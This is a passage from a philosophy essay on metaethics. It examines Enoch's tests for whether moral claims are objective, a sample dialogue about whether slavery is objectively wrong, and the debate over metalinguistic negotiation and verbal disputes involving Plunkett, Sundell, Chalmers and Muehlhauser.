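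This test comes closest to detecting the universal reading, because it depends on the feeling that one standard applies to both people. But if they share a society, that standard could be their society's code. Two people arguing about whether top hats are in fashion also feel that one of them must be mistaken. Deliberation is even less informative, since someone wondering what the code requires isn't consulting their own preferences either.

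The third test is to imagine that our beliefs and practices had been very different. If everyone wore top hats and thought they were stylish, top hats would not be out of fashion. Smoking would cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would likewise still be wrong in a society where everyone accepted it. This test restates the first of the four questions, so it also detects the stance-independent reading, and believers in divine commands pass it too.

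Enoch thinks all three tests point to truths that are independent of what we think or feel about them. None of the tests shows whether someone is using the reason-giving reading. "Smoking causes cancer" passes all three, yet people can still disagree about whether a smoker who doesn't mind dying young has a reason to quit. Claims about suffering pass for the same reason, so the tests can't distinguish the consequence reading from the stance-independent one.

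Enoch notes that a Catholic's beliefs may pass all three tests and still be false. Passing shows only that if the beliefs are true, they are true whatever anyone thinks. In the same way, the tests show what kind of truth people mean to claim when they talk about morality, not whether any moral claim is true in that way. They are therefore suitable for finding out what a person means. Enoch is confident that everyone will react to the tests as he does, but the experiments on ordinary usage give reason to doubt this.

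### A conversation about slavery

Suppose that Ruth has said slavery is objectively wrong and Omar has said it isn't. They agree to ban the word.

Ruth first asks Omar whether he thinks slavery was all right in ancient Rome, where most people accepted it. "No," he says. "It was wrong there too, and the Romans who thought it was fine were mistaken."

"Then suppose the whole world came to approve of slavery," says Ruth, "including you and me." Omar says everyone would be mistaken, because their approval wouldn't make it any better to be a slave. He asks whether God's approval would make a difference. Ruth says it wouldn't, and Omar agrees.

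Omar then asks Ruth what would change her mind. "You'd have to show me that slavery doesn't make people's lives worse," she says, "and I'm counting not being able to leave and having your children sold, as well as the whippings." Omar says the same evidence would change his mind, and that he doesn't expect to see it.

Ruth asks, "Why did you say I was wrong?" Omar explains that he thought she meant that every slaveholder has a reason to stop. "What reason does a slaveholder have if he makes money from slavery, sleeps well and doesn't care who suffers?"

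"The people in his fields," says Ruth. "They're a reason, even if he never gives them a thought."

"They're a reason for you and me," says Omar. "They'd be a reason for him if he cared about them, or if slavery were spoiling something else he wanted."

Ruth and Omar agree that slavery is objectively wrong on the universal, stance-independent and consequence readings, and neither meant the group-relative one. They disagree on the reason-giving reading. Their original dispute was partly verbal because Omar rejected Ruth's whole statement when he objected only to the reason-giving claim he took it to include, which she did believe.

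They could then ban "reason" too. Ruth might say that the slaveholder is making a mistake, and Omar might answer that the man knows all the facts and has reasoned correctly from them. If Ruth replies that the slaveholder doesn't give other people's suffering the weight it deserves, "deserves" is probably just "reason" in another form. This could be one of the rare cases of vocabulary exhaustion. If so, she and Omar may still have a real disagreement even though she can't restate her claim.

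### When the word is worth arguing about

Even if Ruth and Omar each know exactly what the other believes, they might still need to agree on whether to use the word "objective". Suppose they are writing an ethics syllabus for a school and have to decide whether it should call slavery "objectively wrong". Ruth worries that if they leave the word out, pupils will think slavery is a matter of taste. Omar worries that if they put it in, pupils will think moral rules bind people who don't care about anyone.

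Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when people use the word in competing ways without openly discussing how to use it. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes but negotiate what should count as spicy, because the answer will affect whether they add more spice. In another example, people on a sports radio programme argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat belongs on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They agree about the horse's record but disagree about whether "athlete" should cover horses, probably because they disagree about which creatures deserve that sort of recognition.

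The definition of "torture" can have more serious consequences. One speaker calls waterboarding torture, using the United Nations definition, which includes inflicting severe suffering to obtain information or to punish. Another says it isn't torture, using a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as extreme as the pain of organ failure, serious and lasting disability, or death. Each may be right by their own definition. They disagree about which definition to use when deciding how to treat prisoners.

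Chalmers also gives "torture" as an example of a word that matters. He wants people to set aside a dispute about a word only when nothing they care about depends on it. So Ruth and Omar should ask each other what they would lose by giving up "objective", and they can stop arguing about the word if they would lose nothing.

In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) distinguish disputes about how people use a word from disputes about how they should use it. Only the second kind are negotiations. Ruth and Omar could learn how pupils use "objectively wrong" by asking a class what they understand by it, but that wouldn't settle whether the syllabus should use the phrase.

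It isn't clear how common these negotiations are. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021), Plunkett and Sundell accept that many speakers might strongly resist the idea that their dispute is about language. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that Plunkett and Sundell have not adequately explained why speakers would be unaware of what they are communicating, and that such negotiations are less common than the two assume. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people talking don't have to wait for this debate to end. If someone insists that they aren't arguing about a word, it is only fair to believe them until they have tried doing without the word.

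### Can splitting a word hide a shared question?

The councillors could number the senses of "right", calling a policy right₁ if it produces the most total well-being and right₂ if it does most for the worst-off group. Both agree that the port is right₁ and the clinics are right₂. They can still disagree about which to build, and they have to decide because the town can afford only one.

A commenter on *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* raised the related objection that people who disagree about whether an act is moral often have a useful discussion and change their minds. They can do this without changing their definition of "moral", and often without having one. The commenter's examples were the growing opposition to slavery in the nineteenth century and to official racism in America in the twentieth. If abolitionists and their opponents had simply meant different things by "wrong", it is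 hard to see what they would have discussed.

One reply was that such discussions succeed when people's values overlap. For example, someone who highly values all human organisms may change their view of abortion after learning that an embryo is a distinct organism, while someone who doesn't share that value won't. This explains how people can persuade each other without a common definition. But the councillors already agree about the facts, and another reply conceded that there is no rational way to resolve a pure difference in values.

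Muehlhauser gives only part of an answer. He describes an "austere" metaethicist who will tell you what is right once you say what you mean by "right". If you can't say, the austere metaethicist tells you that your question isn't coherent. An "empathic" metaethicist would work out which mental processes led you to ask, to help you find out what you meant. Muehlhauser thinks this is worth doing for moral words, though not for "sound", because moral words are about what we want, which we often don't know. He suspects that people's definitions of "ought" never match what they mean by it. He admits that the details of the empathic method are still unknown, and leaves the subject to later posts.

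The commenter was not satisfied, and asked for an explanation short enough to use in conversation instead of "a brain scan from each person I talk to". Each councillor might learn from the empathic method what they mean by "right", but they would still disagree if one turned out to care most about totals and the other about the worst off. Muehlhauser doesn't assume they share a concept, because he thinks different experiences give people different intuitions about what a word means.

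The method of elimination works better for the councillors, because it requires them to look for any disagreement that remains after they separate the word's senses. They will find that they still disagree about the sentence "The town should build the clinics." Agreeing on that sentence would settle their dispute about what is right, so by Chalmers's test the dispute was not wholly verbal. Numbering the senses hides their shared question only if they stop there.

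Plunkett and Sundell come to a similar view of Moral Twin Earth. Even if "right" means different things on the two planets, the inhabitants can still disagree about which concept people *should* use when they decide what to do. But this explanation relies on "should", and Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that their analysis is harder to apply to the most basic words of this kind. If the councillors ban "should" as well, they will still have only enough money for one project, but they may have no words left to disagree about which one to fund.
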